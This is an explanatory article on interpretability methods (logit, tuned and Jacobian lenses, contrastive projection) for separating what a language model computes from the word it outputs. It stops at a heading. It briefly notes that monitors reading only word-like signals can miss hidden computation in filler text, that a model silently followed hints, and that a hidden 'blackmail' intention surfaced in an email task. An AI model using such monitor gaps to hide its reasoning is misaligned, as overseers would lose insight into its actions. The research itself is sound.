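# Telling what a language model computes apart from the word it says

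## What is the difference between an operation and the word that expresses it?

A language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the insides of such programs to learn what a model does to its input before it produces a word. The word itself doesn't reliably show this. For example, "8" completes both "3 + 5 =" and "the number of legs on a spider is", but only the first calls for addition. The same question can also lead to different words, since the opposite of "small" is "big" in an English sentence, "grand" in a French one and "大" in a Chinese one.

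The operation is what the model does to its input, such as adding two numbers or finding an antonym. The operand is what the operation applies to, such as 3 and 5, or "small". The result is the value or idea the operation produces, such as eight or largeness. The realization is the particular text that expresses the result.

| Prompt | Operation | Operand | Result | Realization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
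| 3 + 5 = | addition | 3 and 5 | eight | "8" |
| The number of legs on a spider is | recall of a leg count | spider | eight | "8" |
| The opposite of "small" is | antonym | small | large | "big" |
| The same question in French | antonym | small | large | "grand" |
| The same question in Chinese | antonym | small | large | "大" |

Different operations can end in the same word, and one operation can end in different words. A monitor that reads only word-like signals can therefore miss a computation. It would miss the fact retrieval and arithmetic that Brauer and Mayrink Verdun (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found in models whose visible text was only filler. It can also report a computation that is not there, because a word that a researcher can read off the model's internal state is not evidence that the model uses the corresponding information. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized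 Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) includes this caution about its own readings.

The table's "operation" column is partly a guess. It lists the operation a person would probably use, but the model may do something else. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, computes "36 + 59". One path estimated the sum while another looked up the last digit in what amounts to a stored table of one-digit sums. If the model also uses a stored table for "3 + 5", the process is closer to recall than the word "addition" suggests, and we would need an experiment to find out whether the two "8"s come from different mechanisms.

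There is some evidence that recall and calculation depend on partly different components. Fartale, Kattamuri and Raja (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, disabled the components they had linked to recall in three families of models. Factual precision fell by up to 15% while multi-step inference stayed intact, and disabling the components linked to inference had roughly the opposite effect. A drop of that size is far from a clean separation, and they describe the processes as "partially distinct". A model can also use several mechanisms for a single task. A circuit is the set of components and connections that accounts for a behavior, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task often fail on another.

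The same operation can also underlie different words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that the component that handles "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" in arithmetic was also active in an academic citation. The journal's volume number was 36, the year before its founding was 1959, and the model was about to give their sum, 1995, as the publication year. When the researchers replaced the component with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. A model can also compute a result without writing it. Given "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model answers 27, and the nine that it apparently computes first never appears in the text.

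### The model and the tools

A model reads and produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026).

The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model) and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. The vector at one position after a given layer is a hidden state. Layers add to it and do not replace it,

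$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + (\text{what the next layer writes}),$$

and the name for this running sum is the residual stream.

After the last layer, a fixed matrix $W_U$, called the unembedding, turns the final hidden state into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If we leave out a normalization step, the logits are $z = W_U h_{\text{final}}$, and a higher logit means a more probable token. Early hidden states stay close to the input token, and the last ones map directly to these scores. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) calls the states in between "computational, but not directly verbal", and these states are what make it difficult to tell what a model computes apart from the word it says.

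A feature is a direction in a hidden state that researchers take to stand for one property. Single neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, so researchers often get their features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i, \quad \text{with nearly all } a_i = 0.$$

Ameisen and colleagues use a related tool, the transcoder, whose features predict the MLPs' outputs. Some features respond to particular input tokens. Others, called output features, mainly raise the scores of particular tokens and have labels such as "say DAG".

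A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to detect a property. The simplest probe is a difference of averages. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, for instance, takes the average state over prompts that imply one concept and subtracts the average over all the concepts in the set. A working probe shows that the information is available, but not whether the model uses it.

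To find that out, researchers change the model's hidden states. Steering adds a vector to a hidden state, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and the model continues from the result. Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the researcher stores a hidden state as the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", then inserts it at the same layer as the model reads "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the patched state carried enough information to distinguish the two cases.

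Most of these tools find what the model stores. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* separates techniques that find variables from techniques that find the algorithm computing them. The spider example shows why both are useful. A feature for "eight" is a variable, and finding it does not show whether the model added to get eight or recalled it.

### Why the two get mixed up

Training scores a model on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and on nothing else. The loss at each position is

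$$L = -\log p(\text{next token}),$$

so an operation earns credit only through the tokens it helps to predict. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, tested how far this shapes what is inside. They trained small four-layer models from scratch on three-digit sums. Some models had to produce the answer as a single token, such as "578", and some digit by digit, starting from the last digit. They then trained probes for each digit of the answer on the hidden state at the "=" sign.

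In the digit-by-digit models, probes could read the digit due next, but their accuracy on the other two digits stayed near chance at every layer. In the single-token models, probes could read all three digits by the last layer. This pattern held whether the input numbers were whole or split into digits. A researcher using probes would describe the models' internals quite differently depending on how the answer is split into tokens, even though the sum is the same.

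These models had little to gain from working ahead, because when the last digit is written first, no digit depends on a later one. But Baeumel and colleagues report that models do partly work out later digits when the task requires them. Attention also lets later positions use earlier hidden states, so training can indirectly reward preparation.

At the last position of a prompt, the hidden state must end up as a prediction of the next token, whatever it held before, because only the unembedding follows the final layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that over the last few layers, the words readable from the state switch from concepts related to the task to the token about to appear. Someone who looks only at late layers will find "8" and very little about where it came from.

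Researchers then add a bias of their own, by choosing what to study according to its effect on the output token. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference as a measure, which means the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Suppose a component writes a vector $v$ into the final hidden state, and let $u_8$ and $u_6$ be the rows of $W_U$ for "8" and "6". Ignoring normalization again, the component changes the logit difference by

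$$\Delta = (u_8 - u_6)\cdot v.$$

This measure is sensible for many purposes because anything that raises both answers equally cancels out. But a component gets the same $\Delta$ whether it adds, recalls or only helps to print an "8" that other components have already determined.

The choice of prompts makes this problem worse. Researchers usually pair each prompt with a minimally altered copy whose answer is a different token, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this for tasks including addition. The obvious way to do it is to change "3 + 5" to "3 + 6". The comparison then cannot separate the operand, the result and the word, because all three change together, and it cannot detect the operation, because both prompts use addition. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar warning with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts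 finds the components that handle the difference between Merkel and Biden, but misses any that make the answer a country.

Ameisen and colleagues face another form of this problem. Their method graphs every feature active on a prompt. The full graph is far too large to read, so they keep the parts that most influence the output token. This cuts the number of features and other nodes about tenfold and loses around 20% of the explained behavior, which is a worthwhile tradeoff for readability. But the graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it omits any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends. An operation could plausibly act this way, by directing the model to the right operand.

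*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) goes further than any of these and proposes that answer tokens, run through the model in isolation, trace the pathways that produce them. If that held in general, the word would identify the computation. The two "8"s are a problem for this proposal because running "8" and "6" through the model in isolation has to pick out the same components whether the question was about a sum or a spider.

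### Two tests

Two comparisons distinguish an operation from the word that expresses it. The fixed-word test holds the word fixed and varies the operation, and the fixed-operation test does the reverse. Both depend on matched pairs, which are prompts designed to differ only in the property under study.

"3 + 5 =" and the prompt about a spider's legs make a loose fixed-word comparison, because one is about numbers and the other about animals. "2 + 2 =" and "2 × 2 =" are much closer, since they share the operands, the result and the word. Any difference between their final hidden states cannot come from the coming "4", but it could be a leftover trace of the "+" or "×" sign in the prompt, so it needs a causal check. Patching one of these runs into the other cannot test this, because both answer "4". A researcher could instead patch each state into a prompt that contains 5 and 3 and leaves the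 operation open. If the state carries the operation, the one from the addition should push the answer toward "8" and the one from the multiplication toward "15".

The antonym of "small" in several languages is the natural case for the fixed-operation test. Whatever the hidden states share before "big", "grand" and "大" cannot be the word "big", but it could be the idea of smallness or largeness, so the operand has to vary too. Heimersheim and Nanda show how to change one thing at a time in a prompt about the Colosseum. Patching from an Italian version of the prompt locates the language, patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the landmark, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates which fact about the landmark the model should recall.

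Neither test is enough alone. To show why, the table lists how different kinds of feature should respond to each test. The middle column uses 2 + 2 and 2 × 2, and the last column uses the antonym of "small" in three languages.

| What the feature stands for | Word fixed, operation varied | Operation fixed, word varied |
|---|---|---|
| The operation | changes | stays |
| The operand or the result | stays | stays |
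| The word | stays | changes |

A feature that persists across languages has passed only the fixed-operation test, and it may represent largeness and play no part in finding antonyms. A feature can also fit more than one row. The "6 plus 9" feature does a step of the addition, but Ameisen and colleagues found that it also directly raises the scores of numbers ending in 5, so it behaves partly like an output feature. In the journal citation, Lindsey and colleagues found that this direct effect was weak and that most of the feature's effect on "1995" passed through later features.

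## What does a hidden state show when it is read as words?

To compare two hidden states, a researcher first needs some description of what each one holds. The cheapest description is a list of words. A lens is a formula that turns a hidden state from the middle of the model into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the researcher reads off the top few tokens. The three best-known lenses share one form:

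$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, norm is the model's final normalization, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lenses differ only in the matrix $M_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$, which change the state before it reaches the unembedding.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens in 2020. It leaves the state unchanged ($M_\ell = I$ and $b_\ell = 0$), so it gives the token the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing to the state.

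*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the Hugging Face site, tries the lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers give "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. "Spider" is neither in the prompt nor a sensible next word, so the lens's words include something besides the prediction.

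The logit lens often shows little besides guesses for the next word. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) applies it to Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, at the last word of "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". The model continues the first with "too spicy for the child" and the second with "shivering in the snow". In the middle layers, the logit lens gives the same sort of list for both: "not", "made", "more". These are reasonable guesses for the word after "was", but none of them relates to food or an animal.

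In earlier layers the logit lens mostly gives noise. The row of $W_U$ for "spider" is the direction for "spider" at the last layer, but an earlier layer may store the same idea along a different direction. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08 for raw mid-layer decoding, compared with 0.30 to 0.36 after a learned linear correction. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the logit lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

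### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for this change of direction. For each layer they train a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, so that the lens's probabilities come as close as possible to the model's final ones. The training loss is

$$\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_{\text{lens}}\big),$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

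This loss rewards any clue to the output. If an early state shows only that the answer will be a color, the best-scoring map already predicts the most likely color. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic report this behavior in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), and describe the tuned lens as tending to "skip ahead" to the output. They also found that in the first third of the model, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from the offset $b_\ell$. The offset is the same for every input, so at those layers the tuned lens's output depends little on the state it is meant to describe.

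The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, which makes some of its successes hard to interpret. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* reports that switching from the logit lens to the tuned lens moves the visible start of one circuit six layers earlier. The circuit may really start there, but the lens could also produce an early start by predicting the output well.

### The Jacobian lens

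Gurnee and colleagues replace the fitted map with a measured one. Suppose we nudge the hidden state at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ by a tiny amount. The final-layer states at $t$ and at every later position $t'$ will shift slightly in response. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that records how much each number in the final state changes per unit of change in each number of the earlier one. The lens uses its average:

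$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t,\; t' \ge t}{\text{average}}\;\; \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

To compute it, they run the model on 1,000 ordinary text sequences of 128 tokens each, work backward from the end of the model to get the derivatives at every layer, and average over positions and then over sequences. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, they stop at the second-to-last layer by default because including the last one sometimes added noise. The result is one matrix $J_\ell$ per layer, which works for any prompt. It replaces $M_\ell$ in the shared formula, with $b_\ell = 0$. Setting $J_\ell = I$ gives the logit lens.

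The averaging separates a word the model could say from a word it is saying here. In a prompt about capitals, a nudge along a direction that stands for France makes "Paris" more likely, and in a prompt about languages it makes "French" more likely. Those effects depend on the prompt, so they should mostly disappear in an average over a thousand unrelated texts, leaving the direction's general tendency to make "France" itself more likely, either now or later. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues call the averaging "the conceptual heart of the method" in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited. In an experiment that illustrates the distinction, Gurnee and colleagues added the "lightning" direction to a user's message. The model reported lightning once the conversation reached a question about injected thoughts, but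 didn't say the word before then.

The tuned lens is also a linear map, so it isn't obvious why derivatives should do better. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, offers an explanation. A fitted map predicts the final state from a state that represents basketball, so its prediction includes everything that usually follows from basketball. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny increase in basketball, which is too small to set off further processing.

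That contrast is weaker than it looks. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* proves that if hidden states followed a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the average Jacobian would exactly equal the slope of the best linear fit to the average of present and future final states. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reply in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real hidden states are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The two maps can therefore differ, but how much has to be measured. The choice of target also matters. The tuned lens targets only the next token, and Nanda's review notes that Jacobian lenses restricted to one position do only slightly better than the logit lens on the paper's tests, so much of the Jacobian lens's improvement over the logit lens seems to come from counting later tokens.

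Ostrow and colleagues also work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length one,

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v),$$

where $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect, $\rho_\tau$ (from 0 to 1) is how steady that effect is across later tokens, and $\rho_c$ (also from 0 to 1) is how similar it is across contexts. The topic of a document would score high on steadiness and the part of speech of the current word would score low.

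This makes operations hard to find. A direction that made the model find antonyms would push toward "big" after "small" and toward "cold" after "hot". Because its effect changes with the operand, $\rho_c$ would be low and the average would lose most of the effect. The average would keep much more of the effect of a direction for the word "opposite". This is an inference from the formula, which Ostrow and colleagues did not test on antonyms. But it fits the words the Jacobian lens does show, such as "opposite", "arithmetic" and "counting", which name operations without showing how the model carries them out.

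### The lenses side by side

Gurnee and colleagues compare the lenses on a question that the model answers with "red" after working out that the planet is Mars. The layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth.

| Lens | Change made before the unembedding | Reading on the Mars question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | none | fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, then "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned | a map fitted to the final output | "red" from layer 38 onward |
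| Jacobian | the average derivative | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

A larger test used six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The score for each lens was how often it ranked the concept near the top at any layer. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step questions and word associations, and large for arithmetic, poetry, misspellings and prompts in other languages. The tuned lens recovered almost none of the concepts in the poetry and association sets, where the next token was only a line break or a period.

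Two lenses can give very different readings of the same state. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the Jacobian lens and the logit lens to one state in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, as the model processes text about the thud of a boot connecting with a sphere. The Jacobian lens gives "football" a probability of 0.54 and "soccer" 0.23. The logit lens gives fragments and punctuation, all with probabilities near zero.

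These tests somewhat favor lenses in general, because every target concept was a single token and the researchers knew which word to look for and at which position. Someone who doesn't know the answer has a list of words for every layer and position, and has to decide which words matter.

### The turn to the next token

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", and the model only counted to five. In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens showed "counting", along with "halfway" and "done", which are in neither the prompt nor the answer. The words "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" were also near the top of its lists. In the last few layers, the next token of the count replaced all of these words.

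Part of this shift is guaranteed, because $J_\ell$ becomes the identity at the last layer and all three lenses agree there. The mathematics doesn't determine how suddenly the shift happens, or where. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens's agreement with the actual next token is near zero through most of the early layers, climbs slowly through the middle, and jumps at roughly 92% of the depth. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* finds a matching pattern in the derivatives. In late layers, a small change at one position mostly affects the output at that position and has very little effect on later ones.

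The same paper tried to make a lens show concepts and the coming token separately, by keeping or removing the derivatives that link a position to itself, but the two kinds of reading got stronger or weaker together. Gurnee and colleagues say that they have no principled definition of where one kind ends and the other begins, and that the next token sometimes appears in the middle layers too. So a "4" in the middle layers of "2 + 2 =" could be the result of the sum or the token the model is about to print, and we can't tell which from the list alone.

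The early layers are also hard to read. In roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens gives noise. Either those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or they do and the lens misses it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* gives some support for the second explanation, since on Qwen3-8B the errors in the lens's linear approximation grow with distance from the output. A variant called the R-lens changes the rules for working backward through the model. It can bring out different directions in early layers, but *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that it adds no new vocabulary.

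### Independent tests

Nanda's review includes a replication on Qwen3.6-27B that reproduced several of the original experiments with only 25 text sequences. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and report others wrongly, and recommends it more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. Ostrow and colleagues tested their theory on four open models and found that the lens does favor strong, steady and consistent directions. But they found that the average Jacobian can be quite different from the individual Jacobians it averages, so it may be a poor guide to any one prompt.

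*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, reports the most negative result. The logit lens recovered the model's next token better than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small, and at 22 of 23 on GPT-2 medium. This is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens, because Gurnee and colleagues also rank it last of the three at predicting the next token and regard that as a virtue. It is harder to dismiss that the Jacobian lens also did worse on the tokens one to five places ahead, which it should be suited to. Still, the actual next few words are a different target from unspoken concepts, the models are tiny by current standards, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

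The post reports that keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$ made the Jacobian lens win at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ranked first across 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Anyone who ranks tokens should be wary of this, because common tokens score well on this kind of measure whether or not the lens has found anything.

In a comment on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a reader describes testing the lens as a detector on a model that silently followed hints, with the criteria set in advance. The lens scored 0.746 on new data and a simple word-frequency method scored 0.690, too small a gap to pass. On control inputs with nothing to find, the lens scored 0.591, which the reader counts as chance. The simpler logit lens is sometimes enough. Brauer and Mayrink Verdun used a Jacobian lens to repeat their study of filler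 text, and it reproduced their logit-lens readings.

### Concepts without a word

The lenses described so far can only name concepts that have a token of their own. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", "blackmail" as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens gets sharply worse as the name of the hidden concept gets longer. Their variant, the template lens, handles longer words by averaging the model's states just before each word would appear. It performed about equally well at all lengths, but someone has to choose the words in advance, and it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

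What a researcher can read therefore depends partly on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's tokenizer has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda's review reports that one of them, "什么意思" ("what meaning"), tends to appear when a sentence is ambiguous. An English-centered model might also represent the ambiguity internally but have no single token for it. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) adds that one token can cover several meanings, while synonyms and translations split a shared meaning across many tokens.

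A list of words also has no grammar. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, we know that the three concepts are present, but not that the model looked up the number of legs on a spider. This may be the most serious gap for this report, because the operation, here a lookup, is what relates the words to one another.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, describe a hidden state in sentences. One model writes a description of the state, and a second model tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. The two train together, and a description counts as good if the second model can rebuild the state from it. Sentences avoid the limit of single tokens and can express how concepts relate. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that this method takes much more computation and can produce confabulations, because the second model can learn to use details that are not in the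 state. Their own "oracle lens" reduces this risk by fixing the second model in advance. At an innocuous word in an email, where the Jacobian lens could show only "black", the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing". However, it accounts for only about 31% of the variation in the rescaled states. Even a fluent description, such as "the model is looking for an antonym", may not match what the model actually computes.

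A concept can also be missing from the list even when there is a token for it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective next. When they had it predict the next word, it correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they asked which part of speech would come next, the word appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model used the information both times. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) reports a similar result over 200 test cases, in which a hidden variable became more or less visible while the model's accuracy stayed the same. An absent word is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

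### A threshold for visibility

Most of a hidden state never shows up as words. At each position in the middle layers, about 25 of the Jacobian lens's token directions are active, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the state beyond what random directions would. They may still be important, since Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens favors can explain arbitrarily little of the variation. But a researcher looking for such weak components against a large background needs to know when one is too weak to count.

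Tuomi gives a threshold for this. Let $x$ be the vector we are reading, with $d$ numbers in it, and let $u_t$ be the direction of token $t$ in the unembedding. The token's share of the vector is $f = \cos^2(x, u_t)$. Now suppose that the rest of the vector points in a random direction. A random direction has a cosine of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with any one token. But there are $V$ tokens, and with so many chances some will match much better by luck. The best accidental match, counting both positive and negative ones, is about $\sqrt{2\ln(2V)/d}$. The real token stands out when its own cosine, $\sqrt{f}$, exceeds the best match from the random part, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{1-f}$:

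$$\sqrt{f} > \sqrt{1-f}\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2V)}{d}}$$

Squaring both sides and solving for $f$ gives the threshold:

$$f^* = \frac{2\ln(2V)}{d + 2\ln(2V)}$$

Phi-2 has $d = 2{,}560$ and a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, so $2\ln(2V)$ is about 23.1, and

$$f^* \approx \frac{23.1}{2{,}560 + 23.1} \approx 0.0089,$$

or 0.89%. A token with less than that share is no better aligned with the vector than the luckiest of the irrelevant ones. The threshold falls as models get wider. With 8,192 numbers and 128,000 tokens it would be about 0.30%.

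Tuomi's example is "fried". In a reading of how "hot dog" differs from "cold dog", taken at the word "dog", "fried" heads the list at layer 5 of Phi-2. It looks like a clear sign that the model has recognized a food. But its share is only 0.6%, which is below the threshold. It can still come first because the logit lens ranks tokens by the dot product

$$w_t \cdot x = \|w_t\|\,\|x\|\cos(x, u_t),$$

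where $w_t$ is the token's full row in $W_U$. A token with a long row gets a high score even if it is poorly aligned. By layer 24, at the word "was", "delicious" has a share of 1.9%, about twice the threshold, and that reading is much safer.

The threshold is only a rough guide, because the background in a real hidden state isn't random. It contains the common function words that fill Phi-2's middle layers, and those can easily pass the threshold without being informative. A share below $f^*$ also doesn't mean that the information is missing. Tuomi trained a probe on plain food and animal nouns and applied it to the "dog" in "hot dog" and "cold dog". In Phi-2 it classified the first as food and the second as an animal with near certainty, even though "fried" was below the threshold. It did the same in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the highest-ranked food word in the reading was only about 60th.

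## How can subtraction remove the shared word and leave the operation?

The reading that ranked "fried" first came from subtracting one hidden state from another, which cancels whatever the two share. If two prompts are about to produce the same word through different operations, subtracting their states should cancel the preparation for that word, and some of what remains may belong to the operations. How well this works depends on how the model stores the preparation and the operations. A made-up example with very small numbers makes these conditions easier to see.

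### An example with four cells

Suppose a hidden state has only three coordinates. The first is the operation (1 for addition, −1 for recall), the second is the answer (1 for eight, −1 for six), and the third is 5 for every prompt. Four prompts cover the combinations of operation and answer: "3 + 5 =", "3 + 3 =", a question about how many legs a spider has, and the same question about an ant.

| | Answer 8 | Answer 6 |
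|---|---|---|
| Addition | (1, 1, 5) | (1, −1, 5) |
| Recall | (−1, 1, 5) | (−1, −1, 5) |

The unembedding rows for the two answers are:

$$u_8 = (0,\ 1,\ 0.2), \qquad u_6 = (0,\ -1,\ 0.2)$$

Taking the dot product of each row with the "3 + 5" state gives "8" a logit of 1 + 1 = 2 and "6" a logit of −1 + 1 = 0. The spider question gets the same two logits, so nobody could tell the two prompts apart from the output. But subtracting the spider state from the "3 + 5" state leaves

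$$(1, 1, 5) - (-1, 1, 5) = (2, 0, 0).$$

The answer and the common part are gone, and the effect on both tokens is zero. This difference is pure operation.

Subtracting the "3 + 3" state instead gives (0, 2, 0), which raises "8" by 2 and lowers "6" by 2. Reading that difference as words gives the answer, "8". Subtracting the ant state gives (2, 2, 0), which contains the operation but changes the two tokens by the same amounts, so it gives the same list of words.

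The drawback is that the pure operation, (2, 0, 0), doesn't match any word in the vocabulary. A researcher can still use it as a vector, for example to steer another prompt. But we can read it as a word only if the vocabulary has a token whose row has a positive first coordinate. If we add the token "plus" with the row (0.5, 0, 0.2), the difference raises the score of "plus" by 1.

With all four cells, we can also test whether the operation and the answer simply add:

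$$I = (h_{\text{add},8} - h_{\text{recall},8}) - (h_{\text{add},6} - h_{\text{recall},6})$$

Here both brackets are (2, 0, 0), so $I$ is zero. The step from recall to addition is the same for either answer, so a difference measured on the "8" prompts will also work on the "6" prompts.

Now suppose the model favors "8" especially strongly for 3 + 5, so its state is (1, 2, 5). The same-answer difference becomes (2, 1, 0), which raises "8" and lowers "6" even though the answer to both prompts is "8". The interaction $I$ is now (0, 1, 0). A researcher with only the two "8" prompts would probably count this leftover "8" as part of addition, and would need the "6" prompts to see that it isn't.

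Even if the interaction is zero, the first coordinate may not be the operation. In both columns, the additions are about numbers and the recall questions are about animals, so a coordinate for the topic would also give zero interaction.

### Reading a difference as words

Tuomi calls the method contrastive projection. The researcher runs two prompts, $c$ and $k$, takes the hidden state at the same position in each, subtracts, and applies the unembedding:

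$$\Delta z = W_U\,(h_c - h_k)$$

The tokens with the highest scores are associated with $c$ and those with the lowest scores with $k$, so the researcher reads both ends of the list. The method requires no training. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, because a token's position also affects the hidden state, and subtraction cancels that effect only if both hidden states come from the same position. Tuomi skips the model's final normalization and finds that this doesn't change the top five tokens.

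Researchers used this subtraction before it had a name. In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied it to two models trained to reason at length. They took 200 school mathematics problems and added a sentence asking for either "detailed" or "concise" reasoning. In the middle layers, the average difference between the two versions read as "detailed" and "extensive" at one end and "concise" and "shorter" at the other. They interpret this as an internal signal for how much to think.

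The prompts contain the words "detailed" and "concise", so the lens may be returning words the model has just read. Some of the decoded words were Chinese although the problems were in English, which makes a direct copy of the token less likely, but the model could still be representing the instruction without acting on it. The better evidence is that Du and colleagues could often control how long the model reasoned by adding the difference to hidden states in these layers.

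Subtraction also works across models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) takes the difference between a model's states before and after fine-tuning and applies the logit lens to the result. Every input word cancels because both versions read the same text, whereas a researcher comparing two prompts in one model has to arrange the cancellation by hand.

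### Three rules for a matched pair

Tuomi gives three rules for this and tests each of them on Phi-2.

**Subtraction works better when both prompts start with the same few words.** The hidden state of a text's first token has a length of 941 at layer 8, compared with about 45 for the other tokens, so any difference in the first token tends to swamp the rest. Tuomi compared "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was", where the difference ought to read as food. At layer 20, changing one "The" to "the" moved the best food word from rank 3 down to rank 12, where rank 0 is the top. When both sentences began with "My grandmother said that", a food word came first. By layer 24 all three versions read as food again, so a shared opening matters mostly for the middle layers.

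Subtraction can remove the shared word if both prompts are read at that word. Tuomi's test pairs each of two contexts with each of two near-synonyms. The speaker spends the afternoon reading a novel or watching a lecture, and finds it extremely "boring" or extremely "dull". When both sentences end in "dull", the two contexts are readable as early as layer 4, with "novels" and "literary" at one end and "seminar" and "attendees" at the other.

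When one sentence ends in "dull" and the other in "boring", the list fills with word endings such as "ed", "ers" and "ly". At layer 1, the mismatched difference has a length of about 30, compared with 3 to 5 for the matched one. "Readers" and "video" appear only from around layer 30 of 32, and they are still mixed with fragments. So replacing an adjective with a near-synonym can hide the context in almost every layer. The design has the same four cells as the arithmetic example, so these prompts could also show whether the effects of the context and the adjective simply add.

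One method uses prompts after which the model predicts the same next word. Tuomi compares "The capital of Japan" with "The currency of Japan" at the word "Japan", where the model expects "is" after both. Tuomi then adds "is" to both prompts and reads them again, at a point where the first leads to Tokyo and the second to the yen.

| Position | Next word | "Capital" end | "Currency" end |
|---|---|---|---|
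| "Japan" | the same ("is") | capitals, city, Population | pegged, denomination, devalue |
| "is" | different | Tokyo, London, Paris, Beijing | yen, dollar, yuan |

The comparison supports the rule, because the answers dominate the list as soon as the next words differ. Tuomi's interpretation of the reading at "Japan", that the model is applying a relation to a country, seems too strong. The words "capital" and "currency" are in the prompts, and "pegged" and "denomination" commonly appear with "currency" in text about money. The reading shows that information about the relation has reached the word "Japan", but the model might not have looked anything up yet.

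Among the earlier arithmetic pairs, "2 + 2 =" and "2 × 2 =" fit these rules better than "3 + 5 =" and the spider prompt. The first two prompts end in the same symbol and have the same answer, and a lead-in such as "On the board she wrote" would satisfy the rule about the opening. The other two end differently, one in "=" and the other in "is", and probably have different numbers of tokens.

### Subtracting an average

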